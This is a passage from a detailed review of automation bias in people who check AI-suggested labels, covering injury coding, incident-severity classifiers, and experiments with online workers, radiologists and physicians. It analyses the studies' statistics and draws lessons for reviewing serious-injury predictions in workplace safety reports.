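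For external cause, which records how the injury happened, the coders corrected 60% of the wrong suggestions and accepted 36% (40% by the counts in one of the paper's tables, which differ slightly from its text). They overturned only 1% of the right ones. Their review still raised the accuracy of the external cause codes from about 85% to 93%. For the major injury factor, the main object or substance involved, they accepted 17% of the wrong suggestions and overturned 2% of the right ones.

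Some of those acceptances were not caused by automation bias. In the previous month, without suggestions, the coders got 9% of external causes wrong. At that rate they would have made about 12 mistakes on the 127 cases, but they made 51. The difference of 39 probably exaggerates the influence of the suggestions, because the software tends to fail on narratives that people also find hard. At least 24 of the accepted errors were in cases that the experts put under "other or unspecified cause", where a careful coder could easily choose differently. To separate deference to the software from ordinary difficulty, coders would have to read and code each case before seeing the suggestion.

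The experts could see the software's codes when they set the reference labels, which could bias the results in the opposite direction. If the experts agreed with some of the software's mistakes, the coders accepted more errors than the table shows.

The overall improvement the researchers report is also less certain than it looks. External-cause coding was 90.9% accurate in February and 92.9% accurate in March, but the February figure covers all records, while the March figure covers only those where the nurse had left the field blank. Even if the two groups were comparable, the results would be consistent with anything from no change to a gain of about four percentage points, given sampling error. The researchers acknowledge that two months is a short trial and that the coders may have been improving anyway.

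Accuracy fell in some of the rare categories, including "threat to breathing". The coders got all 11 such cases right in February but only 8 of 13 in March, and in at least four of the five errors they had kept the software's wrong code. We would expect this pattern from automation bias, and a wrong code matters in this category. But these are a few cases in one category picked from a dozen, some of which improved, so they are little more than a reason to look closer.

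The median record took 37 seconds with suggestions and 41 without. Using a short narrative to judge what could have happened may well take longer, particularly if someone has to phone the site.

A US programme that looks for farm injuries in ambulance records routinely checks its reviewers' decisions. According to *The development of a machine learning algorithm to identify occupational injuries*, trained coders read the records that score above the model's threshold, and a second coder reads every record that the first accepts as a case of interest. Lead reviewers then reread all the accepted records, which can expose false flags that the coders let through, and a random 10% of the rejected ones, which can expose real injuries that they wrongly dismissed. The lead reviewers also use what they find to train the coders. The procedure doesn't cover records below the threshold, so it would miss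 any farm injuries there.

### Event types in a maternity unit

Hospital reports also cover near misses and unsafe conditions, so they are closer to PSIF. *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* (2024) describes a classifier that assigns an event type, such as "medication related" or "equipment or devices", to reports from the maternity units of one American hospital. It chose the correct type for 95 of 126 test reports (75%), and the correct type was among its two most probable answers for 107 (85%).

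Those figures cover only the seven most common of the hospital's 25 event types. The other 18 types account for 27% of the reports, and the classifier can't suggest any of them. Across all the hospital's reports, the correct type would therefore be among the two suggestions only about 62% of the time.

The researchers designed a screen that would show the classifier's two suggested event types, with their probabilities, after the person filing the report types the narrative and presses a button. The words that most influenced the prediction appear in green. A program called LIME finds these words by removing words at random and recording how the prediction changes. The reporter picks an event type from a menu and then answers whether they agree with the classifier.

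The highlighted words could help people spot wrong predictions. Two graduate students judged whether any of the words highlighted in each test report related to the predicted event type. The classifier was right 84% of the time when at least one did, and 52% of the time when none did. A reporter who sees only unrelated words highlighted, such as "our", "handle" and "or", therefore has good reason to doubt the prediction.

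However, relevant words are much weaker evidence that a prediction is right than irrelevant words are that it is wrong. Of the classifier's 31 mistakes, 15 came with at least one relevant word, so someone who treated relevant words as proof that the classifier was right would have accepted nearly half of its errors. In one case it highlighted "pitocin" (a drug used in labour) and "pump" and predicted a medication event, when the correct type was equipment. A busy reporter could easily accept that explanation because it looks sensible.

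The researchers designed the screen in this study, but nobody has used it, and they list automation bias among the topics for future testing. The screen wouldn't record what the reporter thought before seeing the suggestions, so the final question about agreement would add little to what the menu choice already shows.

### Severity in radiotherapy reports

The hospital study closest to PSIF prediction concerns radiotherapy, where a mistake in the dose or beam position can do serious harm. Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, trained models to pick out high-severity reports for early attention. They used 7,094 reports from their own department. A weekly panel of physicists, doctors and other staff had scored each report from 0 to 4 on a "near-miss risk index", and the researchers counted scores of 3 and 4,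 about 16% of reports, as high severity.

On the department's own reports, a simple model based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.82, and a medical language model called BlueBERT reached 0.81. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-severity report gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-severity one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Both models failed on reports from SAFRON, an international collection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The word-count model's score fell to 0.42 and BlueBERT's to 0.56. With only 115 reports in that test, neither score is distinguishable from chance. After the researchers trained BlueBERT further on about 340 SAFRON reports, it reached 0.78.

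In this one case, a few hundred local labels were enough to make a model usable at a new site where it had been useless. It isn't clear what the extra training fixed, because SAFRON's reports come from many countries, describe different equipment and use a different severity scale. To match the two scales, the researchers counted everything above "minor" as high severity, which made up 34% of the labelled reports. The model may have had to learn a new vocabulary, a new definition of severity, or both. An employer that buys a PSIF model trained elsewhere faces the same uncertainty, and should test it on its own blind-labelled reports before letting reviewers rely on it.

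The researchers also show how the threshold determines what reviewers see. They set the retrained model to flag 20% of the SAFRON test reports, then 50%.

| | 20% flagged | 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity reports flagged | 18 of 39 | 31 of 39 |
| False flags | 5 | 27 |
| Precision | 78% | 53% |
| Recall | 46% | 79% |

At the lower setting, nearly four in five flags would be correct, but more than half of the serious reports would never reach the reviewers. At the higher setting, reviewers would read 35 more reports and find 13 more serious ones, but they would have to reject nearly half of the flags. The study had no reviewers, so it did not test whether people would do this.

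Daily triage might be harder for the models than the test was. Staff in the department could add to a report as they learned more about an event. If the training and test texts included those additions, the models were given information that would be missing when a report first arrives and someone has to decide how urgent it is.

The comparison with people is encouraging for the word-count model but narrow. Measured against the panel's consensus on 59 reports edited for clarity, the model scored 0.85, compared with 0.81 for individual members of staff and 0.74 for the retrained BlueBERT. In an earlier study, staff agreed only modestly with one another, scoring 0.376 on a measure similar to kappa. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels and missing details also held back their models. In one report, a patient received one treatment with the wrong headrest. Without knowing the part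 of the body treated and the total number of treatments, the researchers couldn't tell whether to rate it 2 or 3, and that one point decides whether the report counts as high severity.

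## Experiments on people who review AI-suggested labels

The Queensland coders accepted 36% of the wrong suggestions for external cause, but nobody knows how many of those mistakes they would have made without a suggestion. Controlled experiments can measure how many mistakes the suggestions cause, because the researchers decide who sees a suggestion, how it looks and whether it is right. Most of these experiments have used online workers, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than safety experts.

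The risk that a suggested label will sway a reviewer is older than AI. Survey offices often have a second coder check the first one's work. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) compares dependent verification, in which the checker sees the first code, with independent verification, in which the checker doesn't. Independent checkers miss fewer errors, but they still make mistakes, and the method costs more and is harder to organise. Experts who review incident reports without seeing the model's predictions are doing independent verification, with the model as the first coder.

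### The experiment the Bureau planned

In April 2015, a year after it began coding injuries automatically, the Bureau of Labor Statistics proposed an experiment to study how seeing suggested codes might affect its coders. It planned to recruit 1,260 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, all with a record of accurate work on sorting tasks. Each would read 24 fictional injury cases and pick each injured worker's job title from a list of ten.

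A control group of 60 would see no suggestions. The other 1,200 would see three suggested titles per case, and the Bureau would split them into 12 groups of 100 by combining three factors:

- **Reliability:** the instructions describe the program either as highly accurate or as still under test and liable to make mistakes.
- **Extra information:** each suggestion comes with a probability, with a rank or with neither.
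- **Timing:** the suggestions appear before the person chooses a title, or afterwards, with a chance to change the answer.

Half of the cases would leave out the worker's duties, and half would offer three equally plausible suggestions instead of one obvious choice. In half of the cases, the probabilities or ranks would contradict common sense, such as a low probability of "firefighter" for someone who spends most of the day putting out fires. Those cases could reveal automation bias, because the participant has enough information to see that the number is wrong. The people who chose a title first would also leave a record of any right answers they later gave up.

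One weakness of the design is that the right title seems to be among the three suggestions in every case, so a participant who trusted the list and ignored the numbers would never be far wrong. In practice a list can omit the right code, as Nanda and colleagues' system did for 7% of narratives. The control group, which is needed to show whether suggestions do harm, is also small. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, comparing the 600 people who see suggestions early with the 600 who see them late would reliably detect a difference of about 2.4 points, but comparing everyone who sees suggestions with the 60 who don't would reliably detect only differences above 5.6 points.

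The Bureau tested online workers instead of its own coders. It said it had too few coders for a large study, and that taking part might affect how they used the real system later, since a coder who disliked an early version might never consider suggestions again. Online workers could not learn thousands of codes, so the Bureau had them choose familiar job titles instead, which they could do almost as fluently as a trained coder chooses a code. It expected the workers to show the same basic biases as coders and planned to test its own coders in later phases.

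A web search turns up copies of the proposal but no results, and it isn't clear whether the Bureau ever ran the experiment.

### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a large experiment of this kind with 2,784 people from Prolific, a site for paid online tasks. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value for a particular year and category of emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the person had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they controlled where the errors fell, and experts had already established the correct values.

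The experiment varied three things at random. Some participants had to type in the correct value when they marked a suggestion as wrong, while others only had to mark it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants also heard that the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 that everyone got.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, on which three suggestions were right and four were wrong. They measured how many suggestions each person marked as wrong, along with accuracy, over-reliance (which they call "undercorrection") and under-reliance ("overcorrection").

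People who had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong marked fewer suggestions as wrong and accepted more incorrect ones. The researchers conclude that people avoid the answer that brings extra work. This pattern is well known in survey research, where respondents who learn that a "yes" leads to follow-up questions start saying "no".

But those people were also slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval for the difference from just above zero to about four percentage points. Beck and colleagues show the intervals for their other effects only in charts, without numbers. The difference disappeared in a statistical model that also accounted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent.

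Accuracy held up because under-reliance fell. With three right suggestions and four wrong ones, a two-point gain in accuracy means that if over-reliance rose by 4 percentage points, under-reliance must have fallen by about 10. Typing a correct value may have helped people check their work, because somebody who wrongly rejects a suggestion and then looks for the right number will find the suggested number again. The extra work made people accept more suggestions, both right and wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that they simply paid less attention.

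This distinction matters more when most predictions are right. Suppose the same two changes occurred among 1,000 reports, and the model was wrong on 100 of them. Reviewers would accept 4 more wrong predictions and reject 90 fewer right ones, so their accuracy would rise by 8.6 points. If those 4 were missed PSIF cases, the site would be more dangerous despite the higher accuracy.

PSIF review also differs in which decisions create extra work. A reviewer who decides that an event is a PSIF may have to start an investigation, whether that decision confirms a flag or overrules a prediction of "not PSIF", so "not PSIF" is the easier answer in both cases. If experts avoid work as the online workers did, they will reject some correct flags and accept some incorrect "not PSIF" predictions, and an analyst who looked only at the overall acceptance rate might notice neither error. Beck and colleagues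 suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. A safety department could likewise give the investigation to someone other than the person who decides whether the event was a PSIF.

### What people failed to notice

People caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although the rules were on the screen. On one table, 79% of people rejected a correct suggestion that could be recognized as correct only by someone who knew two accounting methods for purchased electricity.

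Part of that 69% failure rate on rule errors must come from people who didn't understand the rule and would have gone wrong anyway. How large a part is unknown, because the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. The result is still a reason not to assume that a reviewer who catches obvious slips will catch errors of judgement. A reviewer may easily notice that a model has read "12 metres" as "12 centimetres" and still accept its classification of a hard hat as a direct control.

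People spent about as long on tables with wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on tables with right ones (55 seconds). They also spent about as long on the tables they got wrong as on those they got right. An employer therefore couldn't identify careless acceptances just by looking for quick ones in the log.

### Bonuses, first impressions and attitudes

The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, or too unlikely, to motivate anyone. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best, in which case a larger bonus couldn't have made up for not knowing the accounting rules.

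It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong. But the paper describes no feedback, so anyone who overlooked the early errors had no reason to trust the AI less. The result is therefore only limited reassurance that a good start won't lead people to trust the AI too much. A safety expert who learns from an investigation that the model missed a fall from height might react differently.

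Participants' attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of their performance that the researchers measured. Some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with less favourable views rejected more suggestions, including more correct ones, but they accepted fewer incorrect ones and were more accurate overall. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) emphasise this finding in the version published in *Harvard Data Science Review*.

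These results are weak grounds for recruiting sceptics. The researchers could randomly assign the bonus but not the attitudes, which may go along with other differences between people, and only 1,230 of the participants had answered the attitude questions. More importantly, four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so the task favoured people who rejected many suggestions. Suppose a sceptic accepts 40% of wrong suggestions and rejects 20% of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 50% and rejects 15%. On the seven scored suggestions, the sceptic would be right 69% of the time and the enthusiast 65%. If the model were right 90% of the time, the sceptic would be right 78% of the time and the enthusiast 82%. The sceptic catches more of the model's errors in both cases, which might justify the lower accuracy if the errors are missed PSIF.

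### Suggestions that change the reference labels

Careful people often differ when judging serious-injury potential, whereas emissions tables have a right answer. The task in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) is closer to judging serious-injury potential in that respect. In the study, 410 online workers were asked to label quotations from community conversations. The main collection consisted of 200 quotations from New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Even without AI suggestions, agreement between workers was low to medium.

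A control group saw only the quotations. Three other groups also saw labels chosen by GPT-4, presented as "suggested tags", as "suggested tags from AI", or as buttons that were already highlighted. Five people in each group labelled each quotation, and a label counted as the crowd's choice if at least three of them picked it. The researchers calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the crowd had also chosen, and repeated this with stricter rules.

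| Workers who had to pick the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's labels shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4 was highest when the labels were already highlighted. People found the tags about as helpful whether or not they were told that the tags came from an AI. This fits anchoring better than special deference to machines, though people who saw unexplained "suggested tags" may have guessed their source.

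The suggestions also changed the label counts. The crowd applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotations without suggestions, and to 19 when shown GPT-4's labels as text. An employer that counts PSIF events from reviewed predictions could see a similar jump after installing a model, even if nothing had changed on site.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded the model against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, as an employer might do without thinking. The same GPT-4 labels had an F1 score of 0.47 against the unassisted crowd and 0.79 against the crowd that had seen its suggestions as text. For one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. When they repeated the test with Llama 3.1, its overall score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

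These results don't prove that the workers accepted wrong labels. The unassisted crowd's choices were not the considered judgment of a panel, and with 20 labels to keep in mind, people may have overlooked some that applied. The suggestions might have reminded them. A PSIF reviewer has only one question to answer, so is less likely to need a reminder. The explanation hardly matters for measuring the model, because once people have seen its suggestions, nobody can tell how much of their agreement with it is independent.

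Workers took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident and passed simple checks of understanding as often as the control group, so nobody could have detected the change in labels from these checks.

The measured rate of over-reliance can depend just as heavily on the reference labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people labelled 50 medical images with the help of an AI. Their over-reliance rate was 15.6% of decisions when judged against the original labels, but 7.8% when judged against an independent radiologist standard on the 27 images with a clear answer.

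Leaving out the 23 ambiguous images accounted for a little over half of the drop in over-reliance. The rest came from five images whose labels changed. On three of them, 101 acceptances stopped counting as over-reliance, and on the other two, 51 acceptances began to. Judging by the counts, the over-reliance rates are percentages of all decisions, so they would be higher if they covered only decisions where the prediction was wrong. A panel that sets aside every report it marks "cannot tell" should also expect measured over-reliance to fall, because the remaining reports are easier.

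### Showing how sure the model is

Showing a probability beside each prediction could help reviewers see where to look harder, but only if the model's confidence distinguishes its right predictions from its wrong ones. A reviewer who saw the model's score of 0.08 for "Wrench dropped. No injury." would have little reason to check that report closely.

The Bureau's experiment would have tested this directly, with misleading probabilities. Recent evidence is less direct. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain. Their confidence barely depended on whether its advice was right, averaging 5.8 to 5.9 out of 7 with correct advice and 5.6 to 5.8 with incorrect advice. These ratings don't show whether people accepted fewer wrong answers.

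Another way to convey doubt is to show the model's two most likely answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. When the model was right, people who saw both answers were right 17.4 percentage points more often than people who worked alone. When the model was wrong, they were right 5.3 points more often, which could be due to chance. The p-value implies an interval from about −3 to 14 points, so a large harm is unlikely. The method seems to have increased justified reliance without adding much over-reliance, at least on questions where the model was unsure. It can't help with a PSIF decision, though, because the two most likely answers are always "PSIF" and "not PSIF".

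### Giving reasons

*AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that explanations can make people accept more of an AI's recommendations, even wrong ones. Across five earlier studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

That condition suggests which explanations might help a safety expert. "Flagged because the wrench fell 12 metres and landed beside a labourer" gives two facts that the expert can find in the narrative in seconds. To check "Not a PSIF because existing controls were adequate", the expert has to find out what the controls were, which is most of the work of judging the event. The expert may instead accept the explanation because it sounds like something a safety professional would write.

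*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and no explanation. The three groups did not differ in self-reported confidence or self-reported reliance on the AI, though the explanations could still have changed what people did. These results give no good reason to count on written explanations as a safeguard, and reading them takes time.

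### Asking for the person's own judgement first

The third safeguard is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the prediction, using devices known as cognitive forcing functions. *AI Watchdog* summarises earlier work in which these devices reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in tasks with a single decision. However, three of them failed to reduce bias in an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients.

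*The explanation makes sense* (2026) shows that people who judge for themselves first can still switch to a worse answer after seeing an AI's. Participants classified news articles, then saw an AI's label with an explanation and could revise their answers. Agreement with the reference labels was 47% before they saw the AI's label and about 50% after. On articles where the AI's label completely differed from the reference label, agreement fell from 26% to 18%. Participants' confidence rose whether or not the AI agreed with the reference labels.

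For every 100 decisions on articles that the AI got wrong, people gave 74 wrong answers before seeing its suggestion and 82 afterwards, a net increase of eight.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases from a set of visual puzzles in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The surer people had been of their first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.75). An odds ratio of 0.58 would lower a 50% chance of switching to about 37%. The pattern held after the analysis accounted for who was right, so confidence seems to have led people to keep wrong first answers as well as right ones. The sample was only 27 people, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data.

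Confidence would be a poor guide for PSIF reviewers. In the Edison Electric Institute's survey, practitioners were highly confident about the tool cases on which they split almost evenly. If committing to an answer before seeing the prediction mainly makes experts more stubborn, they will accept fewer right predictions as well as fewer wrong ones. To find out, an employer would need to compare both acceptance rates with those of reviewers who see the prediction from the start.

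Judgement-first review also gives up much of the time the model was supposed to save, because the expert has to read each report properly before seeing the prediction. A department could ask for a first judgement on a random tenth of reports. This would provide the measurement for a tenth of the extra work, but would leave the other reports without the safeguard.

### From online workers to safety experts

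One large experiment with professionals gives only limited support to the reasonable hope that they are more careful than online workers, who have no career in the subject and will never meet the people at risk of injury.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as assigned by either a person or an AI. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The researchers measured how unfair the mark remained after the teacher had revised it. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that, for harsh scores, the remaining unfairness was 22% larger with an AI label than with a human one. For lenient scores, the label made no significant difference.

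The experiment separates deference to AI from ordinary anchoring, because the score was the same and only its supposed source changed. The 22% is a relative figure, so if teachers left a harsh human score five marks too low, they would leave the same score from an AI about six marks too low. Most of that error would have nothing to do with AI. It is also unclear whether a harsh score corresponds to a false flag or a missed PSIF, so a safety department shouldn't rely on the asymmetry. But the experiment does show that professional knowledge doesn't make people immune to this deference.

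Experiments with medical coders, who translate hospital records into standard diagnosis codes, are more encouraging but don't show whether reviewers catch the AI's errors. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* reports a 13-week randomised trial with ten certified specialists, in which AI assistance reduced coding time while accuracy held steady. The coders may have caught the AI's errors, or the AI may have prevented about as many mistakes as it caused.

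An older test, *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, gives results for each of its eight coders. With suggestions, their median F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.92, but they worked no faster. The weakest coder improved most, from 0.65 to 0.89, while the strongest fell from 0.98 to 0.95. Chance alone would tend to move both scores towards the average, and practice may have helped, since everyone worked without suggestions first. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a coder who is nearly always right has little to gain from suggestions and more right answers to lose. The same would be true of a very good safety expert.

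The influences identified in the experiments probably affect safety experts too. Experts prefer the answer that makes less work, and a suggestion can anchor them, especially when the narrative leaves room for judgement. They differ more from the experiments' participants in what they know. Most online workers couldn't apply the emissions rules, whereas a safety expert may know both the rules and the site. An expert with years of experience may also hold firm views about what counts as a PSIF, and reject a correct prediction that contradicts them.

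The rates shouldn't carry over. Beck and colleagues showed people ten suggestions, and more than half of those they scored were wrong. In the earlier collection of 10,000 reports, about one in 200 unflagged reports was a missed PSIF. An online worker who finds an error on the second table has good reason to check the third. A safety expert may go through hundreds of correct "not PSIF" predictions before the first wrong one appears, and a test with ten tables can't measure how carefully the expert would still be reading by then.

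## Tests on doctors and the evidence on safety professionals

Doctors are more like safety experts than online workers are, because they have years of training and their mistakes can kill people. Studies have also given doctors deliberately wrong AI advice, so the researchers knew which advice a careful doctor should have rejected.

### Radiologists shown the wrong category

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested, but the researchers had simulated the AI and decided which suggestions would be wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

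| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes and an average of more than 15 years in the job for the very experienced group. These radiologists rated five or six of the 12 mammograms correctly despite the wrong suggestion, while the inexperienced ones rated two or three correctly. The very experienced group had only five people, so the 95% interval for its 45.5% accuracy runs from about 34% to 57%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists probably got about half of these mammograms wrong.

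When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored almost the same. A safety department that tested its reviewers only on reports the model got right could likewise find no difference between novices and experts.

The table doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 65% correctly on their own, right suggestions would have added about 17 percentage points and wrong ones would have taken away about 20. If they would have rated 82% correctly, the wrong suggestions would account for the whole 37-point drop.

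Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggestion that was too high, which is like confirming a false flag. This doesn't show that experience protects equally well against a suggestion that is too low, which is like a missed PSIF and is the more dangerous error.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, praises the experiment's design but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gives some support to the pattern by experience. It describes a test with written breast-imaging cases, which are closer to incident reports than images are. Among 20 residents (doctors training as specialists) at two levels of training, the higher level had a strong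 protective effect, with an odds ratio of 0.09. An effect that large would cut a 50% chance of a biased decision to about 8%. With only 20 residents, the researchers are right to want larger samples to confirm it.

### Physicians who had learned to check the AI

Experience takes years to acquire, so an employer might prefer to train its reviewers to question AI. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with access to ordinary reference material and to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to use or ignore. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the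 six recommendations.

*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registration entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, specifies subtle errors that a trained doctor should still be able to identify, so accepting one counts as automation bias.

Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. They looked at the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

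| | No inserted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of each error, because three of the second group's six cases had sound recommendations. If that group did as well on those three cases as the first group did overall, its average reasoning score on the three flawed cases was about 62%. Under the same assumption, the adjusted difference of 14 points would double to 28 points on the flawed cases.

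Only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the flawed recommendations affected only those participants, their loss was closer to 40 points. Both calculations rest on assumptions that can't be checked against the published averages, but they suggest that physicians who read a wrong recommendation often followed it.

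Still, the physicians seem to have resisted wrong advice better than the radiologists did. By the same calculation, their first-choice diagnosis was correct on about 62% of the flawed cases, compared with 20% to 46% for the three groups of radiologists. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, could look things up and could choose not to use the AI, any of which might have helped. However, the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

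Every participant had received AI training, so the trial doesn't show that the training is useless. A group without the course might have done much worse. Both groups had ChatGPT available, so the trial also doesn't show how much the wrong advice hurt compared with no advice. It provides little evidence about clinical experience, because provisionally registered doctors were eligible and some participants may have qualified recently.

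A later trial, which shared two researchers with the first, tested a possible safeguard. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light, averaged from three language models of other families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

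A safety department could copy the traffic light by having other models rate each PSIF prediction. This would work best on mistakes that other models can detect, which may include errors that a researcher inserts into otherwise good answers. If a report contains only "Wrench dropped. No injury.", three more models would lack the same facts as the first, and a green light beside a wrong "not PSIF" could make the reviewer trust it more. The reported gain also combines two changes, rejecting more bad advice and making better use of good advice, and a department would need to know how much each contributed.

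### Whether people and AI do better together

An employer also needs to know whether the expert and the model together make better decisions than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

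People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people working without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the studies didn't test the AI alone.

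AI agents did nearly all of the searching, screening and data extraction for this analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The result is more credible because their earlier analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

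The earlier analysis is also closer to PSIF review because it mostly covers traditional AI. The newer one excludes simple classifiers, so a test of a program that only scores reports wouldn't have qualified. The 2024 figure was −0.27 for tasks in which people choose from a fixed set of options, as a PSIF reviewer does.

These averages combine two situations with very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the screen, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

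| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, someone who always knew which of the two to trust would reach about 95% accuracy on the birds and 88% on the hotel reviews. The participants came close on the birds but fell far short on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves over the AI.

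Comparing the combination with the better of the two is slightly unfair to the combination, because chance affects both averages and the higher one tends to be the one that chance favored. But the combination had the same disadvantage in the bird task and the other cases where people were better, and it still did better there.

Nobody yet knows whether PSIF reviewers are more accurate than an AI model. VelocityEHS did not compare its classifier with experts working alone. An experienced reviewer who knows the site seems likely to be more accurate than a model that is wrong on half of its flags, at least when the report contains enough detail, but a supervisor who has never used a PSIF definition may not be.

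Even if a model performed better alone, letting it decide wouldn't necessarily be safer, because these scores usually give a missed PSIF and a false flag equal weight. Vaccaro and colleagues also acknowledge that legal, ethical or safety concerns may rule out full automation, and the question is then whether the AI improves on people alone. In incident review, "people alone" may mean that nobody reads most reports for PSIF, so even a mediocre combination of person and AI could find more PSIFs.

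The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. For an incident report, the program could extract the height of the fall and the weight of the object while the expert judged whether the safeguards would have worked. But the finding is exploratory, because the studies that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### What safety professionals report about AI

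None of the safety studies described so far matches the tests on doctors, because none gave safety professionals a mix of right and wrong PSIF predictions and counted how many wrong ones they accepted. The Queensland trial comes closest. Its coders saw wrong suggestions, but they coded only what had happened. The over-reliance rate for PSIF review is therefore unknown.

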